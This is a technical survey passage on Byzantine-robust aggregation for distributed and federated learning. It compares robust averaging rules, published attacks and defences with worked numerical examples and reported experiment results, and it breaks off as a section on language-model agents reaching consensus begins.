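Designers can often trade robustness for efficiency. A trimmed mean drops a share α of the values at each end and averages the rest, and its breakdown point is α. *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2023) sets α to 0.0688 to reach an efficiency of 0.95. The trimmed mean then tolerates bad values only if they make up less than 7% of the total.

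The sensitivity curve shows how much one extra value z changes the result, depending on where z lies:

SC(z) = N × [average with z − average without z],

where N is the number of values including z. With the five honest values, the curve for the mean is z − 1, which grows without limit. The curve for the median is flat at 0.3 for every z from 1.1 upwards. The highest point of the curve is the gross-error sensitivity, which is the worst that a bad value can do in one round. Some averages also have a rejection point, beyond which a value has no effect at all. The median has none, so a value of 100 still pulls it as hard as a value of 1.1.

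### The main robust averages

These rules differ mainly in how they treat vectors and in how many of the messages they use:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts each coordinate separately and drops the same number of values from both ends.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. It also has a breakdown point of one half, and for single numbers it is the ordinary median.
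- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the messages. For n nodes of which f may be Byzantine, it scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others and picks the message with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring messages.
- An M-estimator minimises the sum of some penalty on the distances. Tukey's version ignores distant values entirely.

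Krum counts only the nearest messages because, if it counted all of them, one attacker could send a distant value that shifts the centre of all the messages, and a second attacker could send exactly that centre and have it selected. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum withstands this attack if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest messages are not too widely scattered. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of nodes.

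The rules give the following results for the example, with the trimmed mean dropping two values at each end, Krum set for two attackers, and Tukey's estimator at its usual setting.

| Rule | Two attackers send 100 | Two attackers send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.3 | 1.06 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 1.2 |
| Tukey's M-estimator | 1.0 | 1.07 |

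Krum does worst against the quiet attack because the attackers send identical values, which makes each of them look well supported.

### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculate how much accuracy the first two rules preserve when a server trains one model with m nodes. Each node has n data points from the same source, and a share α of the nodes is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses and a fixed number of unknowns, the final error is of the following order, ignoring constants and logarithms:

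median: α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n

trimmed mean: α/√n + 1/√(nm).

The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary sampling error of all the data together, and α/√n is the error the attackers add. One node's average varies by about 1/√n, so attackers can shift their values by that much without standing out. The median's extra 1/n term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. No method can beat the trimmed mean's rate by more than a constant factor, and the median matches that rate when each node has at least about as many data points as there are nodes. But the trimmed mean needs thinner-tailed data, and the designer must trim at least a share α of the values from each end.

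With 100 nodes, 10,000 data points each and 10% of nodes hostile, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001. If the network grows to 10,000 nodes with the same share of attackers, the sampling error falls to 0.0001, but the attackers' term stays at 0.001 unless each node also gets more data.

The error term due to the attackers also grows with the number of unknowns d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, assuming only that the honest messages have bounded variance in every direction, both coordinate-wise rules have an error of order σ√(αd). Better estimators achieve σ√α. For a model with a million parameters, these rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

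### M-estimators and distance-based weights

Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, show that an M-estimator is also a weighted average. Setting the slope of the total penalty to zero and rearranging gives, for each coordinate,

w = Σₗ b(ψₗ − w) ψₗ / Σₗ b(ψₗ − w),

where b is a weight that depends on the distance between a neighbour's value and the result w. Since w appears on both sides, the node starts with a guess such as the median, calculates the weights, updates w and repeats.

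Distance-based weights have almost the same form. They differ mainly in the centre from which the node measures distance and in how the weight behaves at very short distances. In the table, y is the distance, c is a cut-off, and the pull is weight times distance before the weights are scaled to sum to one.

| Rule | Weight at distance y | Pull | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | y | Irrelevant |
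| Median | 1/y | 1 | The new result |
| Huber | 1 up to c, then c/y | y up to c, then c | The new result |
| Talwar | 1 up to c, then 0 | y up to c, then 0 | The new result |
| Tukey | (1 − y²/c²)² up to c, then 0 | Rises, peaks at c/√5, returns to 0 | The new result |
| Distance-based weights | 1/y² | 1/y | The node's own last estimate |

Only the last rule pulls harder as the message gets closer. Its penalty is the logarithm of the distance, which falls to minus infinity at every message, so matching any single neighbour's value counts as a perfect solution. In the earlier numerical example, this rule gave the steering attacker 96% of the weight. With Tukey's weights, a cut-off of 0.05 and the same distances, the attacker would receive 31%.

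The centre also matters because a steering attacker gradually moves its victim's last estimate, whereas the centre of an M-estimator depends on all the current messages, and a minority can move it only a limited distance. But the node then needs an honest majority among its neighbours, which distance-based weights do not formally require.

REF-Diffusion, proposed by Vlaski and colleagues, uses Tukey's estimator in diffusion learning and starts it from the median. Starting there keeps the breakdown point close to one half, and the later steps bring the efficiency close to that of the mean. They tested it on 32 fully connected nodes with ten unknowns, where hostile nodes added the same large number to every coordinate. REF-Diffusion resisted the attack, and it performed about as well as averaging when no nodes were hostile.

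The convergence proof assumes that honest nodes receive a weight of about 1 and hostile nodes about 0. This is reasonable when attackers add 1,000 to their estimates, but an attacker can break the assumption by sending estimates close to the honest ones.

### Leaving the region of honest estimates

An ordinary weighted average of honest estimates lies in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Convergence proofs for diffusion often rely on this. In one dimension, the median also stays within the honest range as long as most values are honest, but a median of vectors can fall outside the honest estimates' convex hull even when most of the vectors are honest.

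Suppose five honest estimates lie on a straight line at (0, 1), (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 0), and two attackers each send (−10, −10). The median of each coordinate is 0.25, which gives the point (0.25, 0.25). This point is 0.35 away from the line, although each coordinate looks reasonable. The geometric median is also off the line, by about 0.12.

Li, Abbas and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-Robot Systems Using Centerpoint*, propose the centrepoint to keep the combined estimate inside the convex hull of the honest points. A centrepoint of n points in d dimensions is a point such that any straight cut through it leaves at least n/(d + 1) of the points on each side, counting those on the cut. Such a point always exists. If it lay outside the honest convex hull, some cut through it would have only attackers' points on one side, which is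 impossible with fewer than n/(d + 1) attackers.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. With 20 estimates, a node can tolerate nine attackers in one dimension, six in two, four in three and one in ten. From 19 dimensions upwards it can tolerate none. The computation also takes longer. For n estimates in d dimensions, where d is at least two, the number of steps grows roughly as n^(d−1), which is around 500 billion for 20 estimates in ten dimensions. Approximate methods are faster but tolerate fewer attackers.

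Li and colleagues simulated 20 mobile robots searching for a target at (4, 4), while six Byzantine robots stood still and always sent (0, 0). The honest robots reached the target when they used the centrepoint, but not when they used the mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. In simulations for the Robotarium, a robot testbed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, robots using either median ended up near the middle of the arena.

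This is good evidence that the method works for robots in two dimensions when the attacker tells a fixed lie. The proof is weaker than it looks because it assumes exact corrections without measurement noise. Noise scatters the honest estimates, so an attacker can push the result towards the same side of the honest region in every round while keeping it inside that region.

Li and colleagues also argue that the centrepoint always gives a lower MSD than working alone, but they assume that the weights on the honest estimates are unrelated to the noise, and an attacker can break that assumption too. With one unknown, the centrepoint is the median. A rough calculation for the ten-node network of the running example gives the median an error of about 0.06 under a steady push from one attacker, compared with 0.03 for a node working alone.

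### Attacks that hide in the honest spread

Two attacks from 2019 made this weakness widely known in machine learning. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, observe that earlier defences were designed for attackers who send grossly false values. Their attackers instead shift every parameter by the largest amount that still looks normal.

Suppose 24 of 50 nodes are hostile. A majority is 26, so the attackers need only two honest nodes that lie further out than they do. Baruch and colleagues have all 24 attackers send a value 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the point below which 96% of a normal distribution falls. That value then probably becomes the median. A later version of the formula counts only the 26 honest nodes and gives about 1.43. The attackers can estimate the mean and the spread from their own data, so they don't need to see the honest messages.

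When 20% of nodes were hostile, the attack cut the accuracy of a model that recognises everyday photos by 50%. It also defeated Krum. Even the best honest message is far from the mean in a few of its thousands of parameters, so a message that is slightly off in all of them can score better.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) presents an attack on the direction of the combined correction. A robust average guarantees that this correction stays within some distance of the honest mean, but training improves a model only if the correction points roughly the right way. Suppose the honest corrections are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. If two attackers send −4 and −2, the median becomes −0.1, which reverses the step. The attack works against the median with large reversed corrections and against Krum with small ones.

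Near the end of training, the true correction shrinks towards zero while the noise stays about the same, so a bounded error is large enough to reverse the sign. Xie and colleagues prove this only for cases where almost half of the nodes are hostile, and their experiments used 11 or 12 attackers out of 25.

### How sensitivity curve maximisation works

*A Little Is Enough* uses the normal curve as a stand-in for the defence. Schroth and colleagues work from the defence itself and send the value at which its sensitivity curve is highest. The attacker chooses the identical messages Z that maximise

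‖SC(Y, Z)‖²,

where Y is the set of honest messages. Up to a constant, this is the squared distance between the attacked result and the honest one. The attack assumes that the attacker knows Y and the averaging rule.

The 2023 version derives the best value for each rule:

- For the trimmed mean, it lies just inside the largest honest value that survives the trimming.
- For Talwar's estimator, it lies at the cut-off, which is about 2.8 robust standard deviations from the median at the usual setting.
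- For Tukey's estimator, it lies at the peak of the pull, c/√5, or about 2.1 robust standard deviations.

The attackers' own messages change the median and the spread, so the attackers repeat the calculation once with their messages included. In the example with five honest values, the two attackers then send about 1.7, which moves Tukey's estimate to about 1.17. Sending 100 left the estimate at 1.0 and sending 1.2 moved it to 1.07, so the most harmful false value is between 1.2 and 100.

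*Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2024) extends the attack to rules that combine whole vectors, and aligns the attacker's pushes over time. Alignment matters because many messages are equally harmful in a single round. Against a coordinate-wise M-estimator with ten unknowns, the attacker can push each coordinate up or down, which gives 1,024 equally harmful vectors. If it chose among them at random each round, its pushes would mostly cancel.

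To find the best message for round i, Schroth and colleagues expand the squared length of two successive pushes together. This produces the term

2 ‖SCᵢ₋₁‖ ‖SCᵢ‖ cos(SCᵢ₋₁, SCᵢ),

which is largest when both point the same way. The theorem maximises an upper bound on the drift and ignores the honest corrections. In practice the attacker uses a simpler rule. It maximises the current push, subject to the cosine staying close to 1.

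### Why the breakdown point does not settle the matter

Even if Byzantine nodes can shift the estimate by only a bounded amount in each round, the error may still grow without bound, depending on how strongly the honest nodes' measurements correct it. The figures here are illustrative calculations for diffusion LMS with the coordinate-wise median in a fully connected network, not results from Schroth and colleagues.

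In the ten-node network with two unknowns, one attacker that always sends values on the same side shifts the median slightly towards that side. The honest nodes end up roughly 0.1 from the true position, about twice the typical error of a node working alone. As with R-DLMSAW, a smaller step size does not help.

With more attackers the error may have no limit. Each honest node corrects its estimate with a single measurement, and errors in the other coordinates make many of these corrections point the wrong way in any given coordinate. If the measurement vectors are Gaussian and the estimate is equally wrong in all M coordinates, the share of honest corrections that point towards the truth in one coordinate is at most

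1/2 + (1/π) arctan(1/√(M − 1)).

The share of honest messages that move towards the truth is 75% for two unknowns and 60% for ten. The median moves towards the truth only if more than half of all messages do. Attackers can therefore drive it away indefinitely once they make up a third of a large network with two unknowns, or about 17% with ten. The median's breakdown point of one half still holds within each round. Nodes could raise these limits by averaging many measurements before each correction, which makes the honest corrections agree more closely.

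### Simulations on diffusion learning

In the 2023 tests by Schroth and colleagues, 32 nodes estimated ten unknowns, with a 70% chance of a link between any two nodes. Every honest node had an honest majority in its neighbourhood. Every rule tested diverged under at least one attack, and usually did worst under the attack designed for it. An exception was the attack designed for Tukey's estimator, which hurt Talwar's slightly more.

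The trimmed mean was easy to defeat at this setting. A node in such a network combines about 23 estimates, and 6.88% of 23 is 1.6, so two attackers exceed the number it can tolerate.

The 2024 tests used 30 nodes with the same chance of a link. They repeated the estimation task and added handwritten digit recognition. The table combines both sets of tests. The iterative outlier scissor repeatedly removes the message furthest from the average. Self-centred clipping measures each message's difference from the node's own estimate, as distance-based weights do, but shortens any difference above a fixed or adaptive maximum to that maximum.

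| Rule | Digit accuracy without attack | Reported effect of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | About 98% | Very large values are enough to make it diverge |
| Trimmed mean | About 98% | Diverged in the estimation task |
| Coordinate-wise median | About 96% | Large values against the honest direction slowed learning, or stopped it with many attackers |
| Geometric median | About 96% | No attack result reported |
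| Huber, coordinate-wise | 96% to 98% | Tailored attack reduced digit accuracy to random guessing |
| Tukey and Talwar | 96% to 98% | Diverged in the estimation task |
| Multi-Krum | About 98% | No attack result reported |
| Iterative outlier scissor | About 98% | Tailored attack did more damage than large values or *A Little Is Enough* |
| Self-centred clipping | About 98% | Large values did the most damage when the maximum was adaptive |

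The Huber estimator's collapse is the clearest result, since random guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time. Schroth and colleagues conclude that a perfectly robust rule seems very difficult, if not impossible, as long as a node uses any information from its neighbours. Their simulations support this for the rules they tested against an attacker that sees every honest message. The simulations provide no evidence about the geometric median or Multi-Krum. The evidence is weaker for self-centred clipping, because the attacker could not find a message that was both the most harmful in each round and aligned over time, and the best attack on that rule remains an open question.

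### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Schroth and colleagues first suggested that nodes could choose their averaging rule at random, so that an attacker cannot tailor its message to the rule. They were less optimistic in a later analysis, because the sensitivity curve of a random mixture is the average of its members' curves, so one weak rule makes the whole mixture weak. *FedStrategist* (2025) also treats predictability as the main flaw of fixed rules, and has the server choose among rules as conditions change.

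Other designs reduce the spread among honest nodes' estimates before averaging. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) mixes each message with its nearest neighbours, then takes a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Its test attackers see the honest messages and send each victim a different message. Their attacks include *A Little Is Enough* and the reversal attack of Xie and colleagues. *RESIST* (Fang and Dixit, 2025) has nodes exchange and screen messages several times between corrections, which brings the honest estimates closer together before new noise arrives.

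Limiting the length of messages is less reliable. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that a fixed limit helps against some attacks but is useless or even harmful against others, so they adapt the limit to the messages. The results for self-centred clipping suggest some caution, because attackers can influence an adaptive limit.

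*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, though engineers had long preferred it to Krum. Its error bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic cases. The bounds apply to a single average, so they do not rule out small errors that add up over many rounds.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) shows that an adaptive attacker can skew the median of means in a chosen direction, even though the method provably limits the effect of any one message. The method splits the messages into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The defence held against one hostile node in 20 but failed against more.

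The problem is much smaller when nodes need only one exchange. *On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* (2025) combines finished local estimates with a Huber-type average, and a bounded shift stays bounded because no later round can add to it. Diffusion has no final round because its nodes keep averaging to follow changing targets. Defences for repeated averaging can use earlier messages, but they must also handle honest nodes whose data differ, which widens the spread of honest messages in which an attacker can hide.

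## Training a shared model when honest nodes' data differ

In federated learning, each node uses its own data to compute a gradient, the direction in which changing the model would raise its loss fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model a small step the opposite way. In networks without a server, nodes do much the same by averaging with their neighbours.

Honest nodes send different gradients for two reasons. First, each node computes its gradient from a small random sample of its data, which adds noise that averages out over time. Second, the nodes hold different kinds of data. This heterogeneity does not average out, so a children's hospital and a veterans' hospital will keep sending different gradients however long they train. An attacker can disguise false gradients as either kind of variation.

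### Why some error is unavoidable

Suppose nine nodes report 0 and one reports 10. The mean of the honest nodes' values is 1 if the node reporting 10 is honest, and 0 if it is Byzantine. The server receives the same messages in both cases and must give the same answer, so in one of them it is off by at least 0.5.

The same argument works for any numbers. Let a share δ of the nodes report a and the rest report 0. If all are honest, the mean is δa and the variance between nodes is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)a². If that share is Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. Any answer is off by at least δa/2 in one of the two cases, so

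squared error ≥ δ²a²/4 = δζ² / (4(1 − δ)).

In the example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 9, which gives 0.25, the square of 0.5.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a matching result for training. For any algorithm, honest nodes can have data that leave the final squared gradient at least of order δζ², whereas a perfectly trained model would have a gradient of zero. Longer training does not help, because the server still cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest node with unusual data. No method can beat this limit without changing the goal or the assumptions.

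One such change is to have each node estimate only its own target. A node whose own data point to 0 can test both values on those data and reject 10, whether or not the tenth node is honest. This is why the loss-based rule's guarantee holds for any number of Byzantine neighbours. A network estimating the common average can't run this test, because only the tenth node has the tenth node's data. But nodes that estimate only their own targets learn nothing from honest nodes whose data differ, and they do not end up with one model that works for every node.

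Another way out is a model large enough to fit every honest node's data at once. Honest gradients then all shrink to zero at the same solution, and a steady push from an attacker stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training converges to the right answer if the variance between honest gradients is at most B² times the squared length of their mean, with

B² < 1/(60cδ),

where c measures the quality of the averaging rule. Even with c = 1 and 10% Byzantine nodes, B² must be below 1/6, so honest nodes must already agree closely. The condition cannot hold when honest nodes want different answers to the same input.

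### Why a rule needs memory

Noise is a separate problem that arises even when all nodes have the same kind of data. Suppose that in every round one of the ten nodes sends 10 and the others send 0. If a different node sends the 10 each time, the 10s may be ordinary noise, in which case the mean of 1 is right. Noise is a very unlikely explanation if the same node always sends it. A rule that uses only the current round's values cannot distinguish the two cases.

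Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, turn this into a theorem. It covers every rule whose result stays the same when the messages within each round are swapped between senders, which includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For strongly convex losses, some problem leaves any such rule with an excess loss of at least order

δσ²/m,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and m is the smallest curvature of the loss. The error remains however long the nodes train. The proof needs at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine nodes for t rounds, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds, so it does not cover small networks.

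The running averages behind distance-based weights do not record the direction of a neighbour's messages, so they do not help distinguish a neighbour that always pushes the same way from one whose small errors cancel.

Karimireddy and colleagues use momentum, which does preserve direction. Each node sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mₖ(i) = (1 − β) gₖ(i) + β mₖ(i−1).

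With β = 0.9, momentum averages over roughly the last ten rounds and shrinks the random part of an honest message to about 23% of its former size, while the attackers' steady push keeps its full size. In *A Little Is Enough*, attackers could hide about 1.4 standard deviations from the honest mean. With momentum, the same push would be about 6 of the new, smaller standard deviations from the mean. The attackers can reduce the push to stay hidden, but they then do less than a quarter of the damage.

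The server combines these messages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v, shortens any difference from v that is longer than a maximum τ, and adds the average of the shortened differences:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σₖ (mₖ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mₖ − v‖).

If v is 0 and τ is 2, a node that sends 10 moves the result by 0.2 instead of 1. No node can move it by more than τ/n in one step.

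For nodes with the same kind of data, the proof shows that the average squared gradient falls towards zero in proportion to

σ √((1/n + δ)/T)

over T rounds. This requires smaller steps and a longer memory for longer runs, whereas diffusion LMS keeps its step size constant. The guarantee for clipping is also very loose. It covers up to 10% Byzantine nodes and bounds the squared error by 4,000δρ², where ρ is the typical distance between two honest messages. With 10% Byzantine nodes, the error could be 20 times that distance.

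The experiments are more encouraging. Karimireddy and colleagues used 25 nodes to train a model on everyday photos. Five of the nodes were hostile, except in tests of the reversal attack of Xie and colleagues, where 11 were. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all tests. Against the reversal attack and *A Little Is Enough*, centred clipping performed almost as well as training without attackers.

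An attacker can also exploit the defence's use of past updates. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that estimates the centre of the clipping from the momentum the server broadcasts. Schroth and colleagues say the attacker then pushes at right angles to the honest direction. The 2022 paper proposes an improved defence that needs about as much computation as centred clipping.

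Even a perfect memory would not remove the limit imposed by differences in honest nodes' data, because a node that sends 10 in every round may be an attacker or an honest node with different data.

### Mixing messages before averaging them

Robust averages can fail even without an attacker when honest nodes' data differ. If six honest nodes report 1 and five report −1, the mean is 0.09, but the median and Krum both return 1. A model trained with these rules learns only from the most typical nodes.

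In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues design a "mimic" attack that exploits this weakness. All the Byzantine nodes copy one honest node, so its data count several times over. No filter can identify the copies as false, because each matches a message from an honest node.

Their remedy is to group the messages at random into buckets of s messages, average each bucket, and apply the robust rule to the averages. This divides the variance between honest messages by s, but one Byzantine message can spoil a whole bucket. With 25 nodes, 5 of them Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which at most 5 are spoiled. Buckets of three give only 9 averages, so 5 spoiled ones would be a majority.

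The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits when nodes hold different digits. The test without attackers used 20 nodes and made some digits much rarer than others. The mimic test used 25 nodes, 5 of them hostile, and kept all digits equally common.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of two | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
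| Krum | 90% | 93% | 37% | 53% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80% | 96% | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 83% | 97% | 79% | 91% |
| Centred clipping | 99% | 99% | 92% | 93% |

The plain mean did at least as well as every robust rule in these tests. Mimicry harms the robust rules mainly because they discard unusual honest messages, so using one under this attack is worse than using no defence.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable bucket size, Krum and the geometric median have an expected squared error of order δρ², the best possible order. For the coordinate-wise median, their bound also grows with the number of parameters. These bounds hold on average over random groupings, but an unlucky grouping can put similar nodes together and leave the bucket averages as far apart as the original messages.

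In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) avoid relying on chance. They rate a rule by a coefficient κ, where the rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest messages. With n nodes, f of them Byzantine, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is about 0.01 for one Byzantine node in 100. The trimmed mean's κ is of about that order. Krum and the two medians have a κ of about 1, ignoring constants, so their error can be as large as the honest spread even when almost every node is honest.

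In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages closest to it, including the message itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with eleven nodes and f = 2, each message of 1 becomes 0.33 and each message of −1 becomes −0.11. The median falls from 1 to 0.33, much closer to the true mean of 0.09.

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing lowers κ to order f/n for all these rules if fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine. The final squared gradient is then of order f/n times the variance between honest nodes, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Mixing does not use random grouping, but the server has to know f and compare every pair of messages.

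### Clipped gossip in networks without a server

Gossip is repeated averaging between neighbours, like the combination step of diffusion. A node in such a network has an advantage over a server because it has at least one value that is certain to be honest, its own. Clipped gossip, the self-centred clipping described earlier, limits every neighbour's difference from this value to τ.

As *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) reports, analyses show that training with clipped gossip converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The theory sets the maximum by

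τₖ² = (1/δₖ) Σₗ aₗₖ E‖xₖ − xₗ‖²,

where δₖ is the total weight node k gives to its Byzantine neighbours and the sum covers only honest nodes. To calculate this, a node would have to know which neighbours are honest, and the paper objects that this breaks a basic assumption of the problem. A practical version treats the closest neighbours as the honest ones, but *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) notes that no theory supports this choice.

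Even the ideal maximum would not protect the diffusion network in the running example. With ten fully connected nodes, equal weights and honest messages about 0.006 apart, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.017. A single attacker could push every honest node by 0.0017 per round in the same direction. The honest nodes' measurements remove only 1% of the error per round, so by a rough calculation these nodes would end up about 0.17 from the truth, compared with 0.042 for a node working alone.

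Sparse networks are harder to protect because attackers can exploit the few links between groups. Suppose 20 honest nodes hold the value 5 and another 20 hold 0. Nodes in the same group are all linked, but each has only three links to the other group. Three Byzantine nodes connect to everyone in the first group and act as if they belonged to a third group that holds 10.

Each node in the first group has three neighbours from a group at 0 and three that seem to come from a group at 10. If the neighbours at 10 are the attackers, the honest mean is 2.5. If the attackers are at 0 and the 20 nodes at 10 are honest, the mean is 7.5. Nodes that use only their neighbours' messages cannot distinguish the two cases, so their answer is off by at least 2.5 in one of them, even though only 3 of each node's 25 neighbours are Byzantine. If all 43 nodes were linked, a trimmed mean that dropped three values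 at each end would give 2.7 in the first case, an error of only 0.2.

A limit on the share of Byzantine neighbours is therefore not enough on a sparse network. Honest groups also need more links to one another than the attackers have to each node. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* tests clipped gossip and several alternatives on a "Two Worlds" network and on random networks with different numbers of links. It adds momentum to every method, including one originally published without it, because earlier work found momentum essential for robustness. Some of these methods use a step size calculated from the network of honest nodes, which a real node could only estimate.

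### Learning the combination weights

Most of these defences either treat all messages equally or remove some and weight the rest equally. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, return to error-driven weights. Their method, FedLAW, chooses the model θ and the weights w together by minimising

Σₖ wₖ fₖ(θ),

where fₖ is node k's loss. On top of the usual conditions for combination weights, no weight may exceed a cap t, and at most s weights may be above zero.

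Without the cap and the limit s, the best weighting for a fixed model would give all the weight to the node with the lowest loss, and an attacker could get it by reporting a loss of zero.

Each round works as follows:

1. The nodes send their gradients, and the server makes a trial update with the current weights.
2. The nodes report their losses and gradients for the trial model.
3. The server gives each node the score wₖ + αβ(gₖ·ḡ) − βf̃ₖ. Here gₖ is the node's original gradient, ḡ is the weighted average of the new gradients, f̃ₖ is its reported loss, and α and β are step sizes for the model and the weights.
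4. It keeps the s nodes with the highest scores, adjusts their weights to satisfy the cap and the sum, and updates the model with the new weights.

A node gains weight if its gradient agrees with the group's and its reported loss is low. The loss helps detect attackers that train on false data, while the gradient helps detect those that report a normal loss but send a false gradient.

The weights have little room to vary. In the tests with 200 nodes, 80 of them hostile, s was 120 and the cap was 1/110. The largest possible weight was only 9% above the equal share of 1/120, so the server was mostly learning which 80 nodes to exclude. The server was also given the number of attackers. Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with s = n and reducing it gradually when this number is unknown.

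The limit from heterogeneity still applies to FedLAW. If nine nodes report 0, one reports 10, and s = 9, FedLAW would exclude the node that reported 10 whether or not it was honest. In one test on handwritten digits, where 10% of the nodes were hostile and sent reversed gradients, about 29% of the nodes FedLAW excluded were honest.

### What the guarantee covers

Parsa and colleagues prove that the expected combined gradient stays within a distance η of the true mean gradient if fewer than about half of the nodes are Byzantine. The server must also limit the length of hostile gradients. If H is the typical distance between honest nodes' average gradients and their overall mean, and b is the number of Byzantine nodes, the bound is at least

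2H√b + 2bH/√(n − b).

For 200 nodes, 80 of them Byzantine, this is about 32H. To guarantee even a roughly correct direction, η must be smaller than the length of the mean gradient, so H could be at most about 3% of that length. That is a strict condition for a method meant for data that differ widely between nodes. At a fixed share of Byzantine nodes, the bound also grows with the size of the network, while the unavoidable error does not.

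This bound assumes that attackers report their true losses. A separate theorem covers false reports and adds a term that depends on the average honest loss. With a step size of 0.01 and an average loss of 1, that term alone would allow a gradient error of about 100. Parsa and colleagues also prove that the weights settle and that training converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, but its size depends on the same bounds.

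### Experiments with up to 40% hostile nodes

The 200 nodes in the tests formed ten groups, one for each class of image. In the harder setting, each group received 90% of the images of its class. Attackers took over whole groups, so when they controlled 40% of the nodes, they held most of the images of four classes. The table shows accuracy in this setting, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | FedLAW, digits | Best other defence, digits | Plain mean, digits | FedLAW, photos | Best other defence, photos | Plain mean, photos |
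|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | 87.5% | 87.5% | 56.1% | 58.9% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| Reversed gradients | 87.4% | 83.8% | 10.0% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 10.0% |
| Backdoor | 87.9% | 81.5% | 79.7% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 55.9% |
| Reversed gradients, then noise from other nodes | 87.5% | 85.5% | 68.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 70.1% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 28.3% | 34.1% | 33.0% |

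FedLAW was at or near the top against the first four attacks. Its advantage was large in some cases, such as reversed gradients on digits, and negligible in others. The backdoor figures measure accuracy on ordinary images, so they don't show whether FedLAW stops hidden triggers.

Against the *A Little Is Enough* attack, FedLAW did worse than the plain mean on both tasks. Parsa and colleagues' own results count against their argument that hostile gradients which agree with the honest ones are too weak to do much harm. As the hostile share rose from 10% to 40%, the plain mean's accuracy on photos fell from 66.5% to 33.0%. In a harder test with 100 classes, the same attack with 40% hostile nodes reduced every method to 1%, the level of random guessing.

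### What stops an attacker from collecting all the weight

The cap stops a single attacker. In these tests, no node could have more than 0.9% of the weight, whereas in the earlier example one steering attacker received 96% under distance-based weights. But 80 attackers at the cap would together hold 73%, so the defence against a coalition depends on the scores.

The scores depend partly on losses that the nodes report, because the server has no data of its own. Under the loss-based rule, by contrast, a neighbour cannot simply claim a low loss. Parsa and colleagues propose that the server reject suspiciously low losses. They also tested attackers that sent nearly reversed gradients and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The attackers' average weight still fell from 0.5% to almost zero, in about 22 rounds when they reported the honest average and about 28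 when they reported a lower loss.

That is good evidence of robustness to attackers whose gradients clearly conflict with the honest ones, but weak evidence of robustness to attackers that agree with the group on most things and push steadily in one direction. The scores barely penalise that kind of attack.

An attacker could also wait until the weights stop changing. FedLAW updates its weights only during the first 20 rounds, out of 200 for digits and 400 for photos, on the assumption that attacks begin early. A hostile node that behaves well during those rounds would keep its weight for the rest of training. The server would then be using a fixed weighted average, and only the limit on gradient length would restrain the attacker. Parsa and colleagues note that the server could keep updating the weights, or refresh them from time to time, but that this would require more communication.

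Diffusion could also cap its distance-based weights, but the cap would have to be fairly high. A node that combines ten estimates cannot cap each weight below a tenth, and in the ten-node example an attacker with about a ninth of the weight was enough to make cooperation worse than working alone.

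## Language-model agents agreeing on a number

The nodes in the earlier cases follow formulas, but a language-model agent reads its neighbours' messages as text and writes a reply. A designer can therefore control what the agent reads but has much less control over what it does next.

Researchers have used a simple task to test whether methods from fault-tolerant consensus still work under these conditions. Each honest agent starts with a number, and the agents exchange numbers for several rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents end up with the same number. Unlike nodes in diffusion LMS, the agents take no measurements that could move their estimates towards a true value.

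### The 3B + 1 theorem

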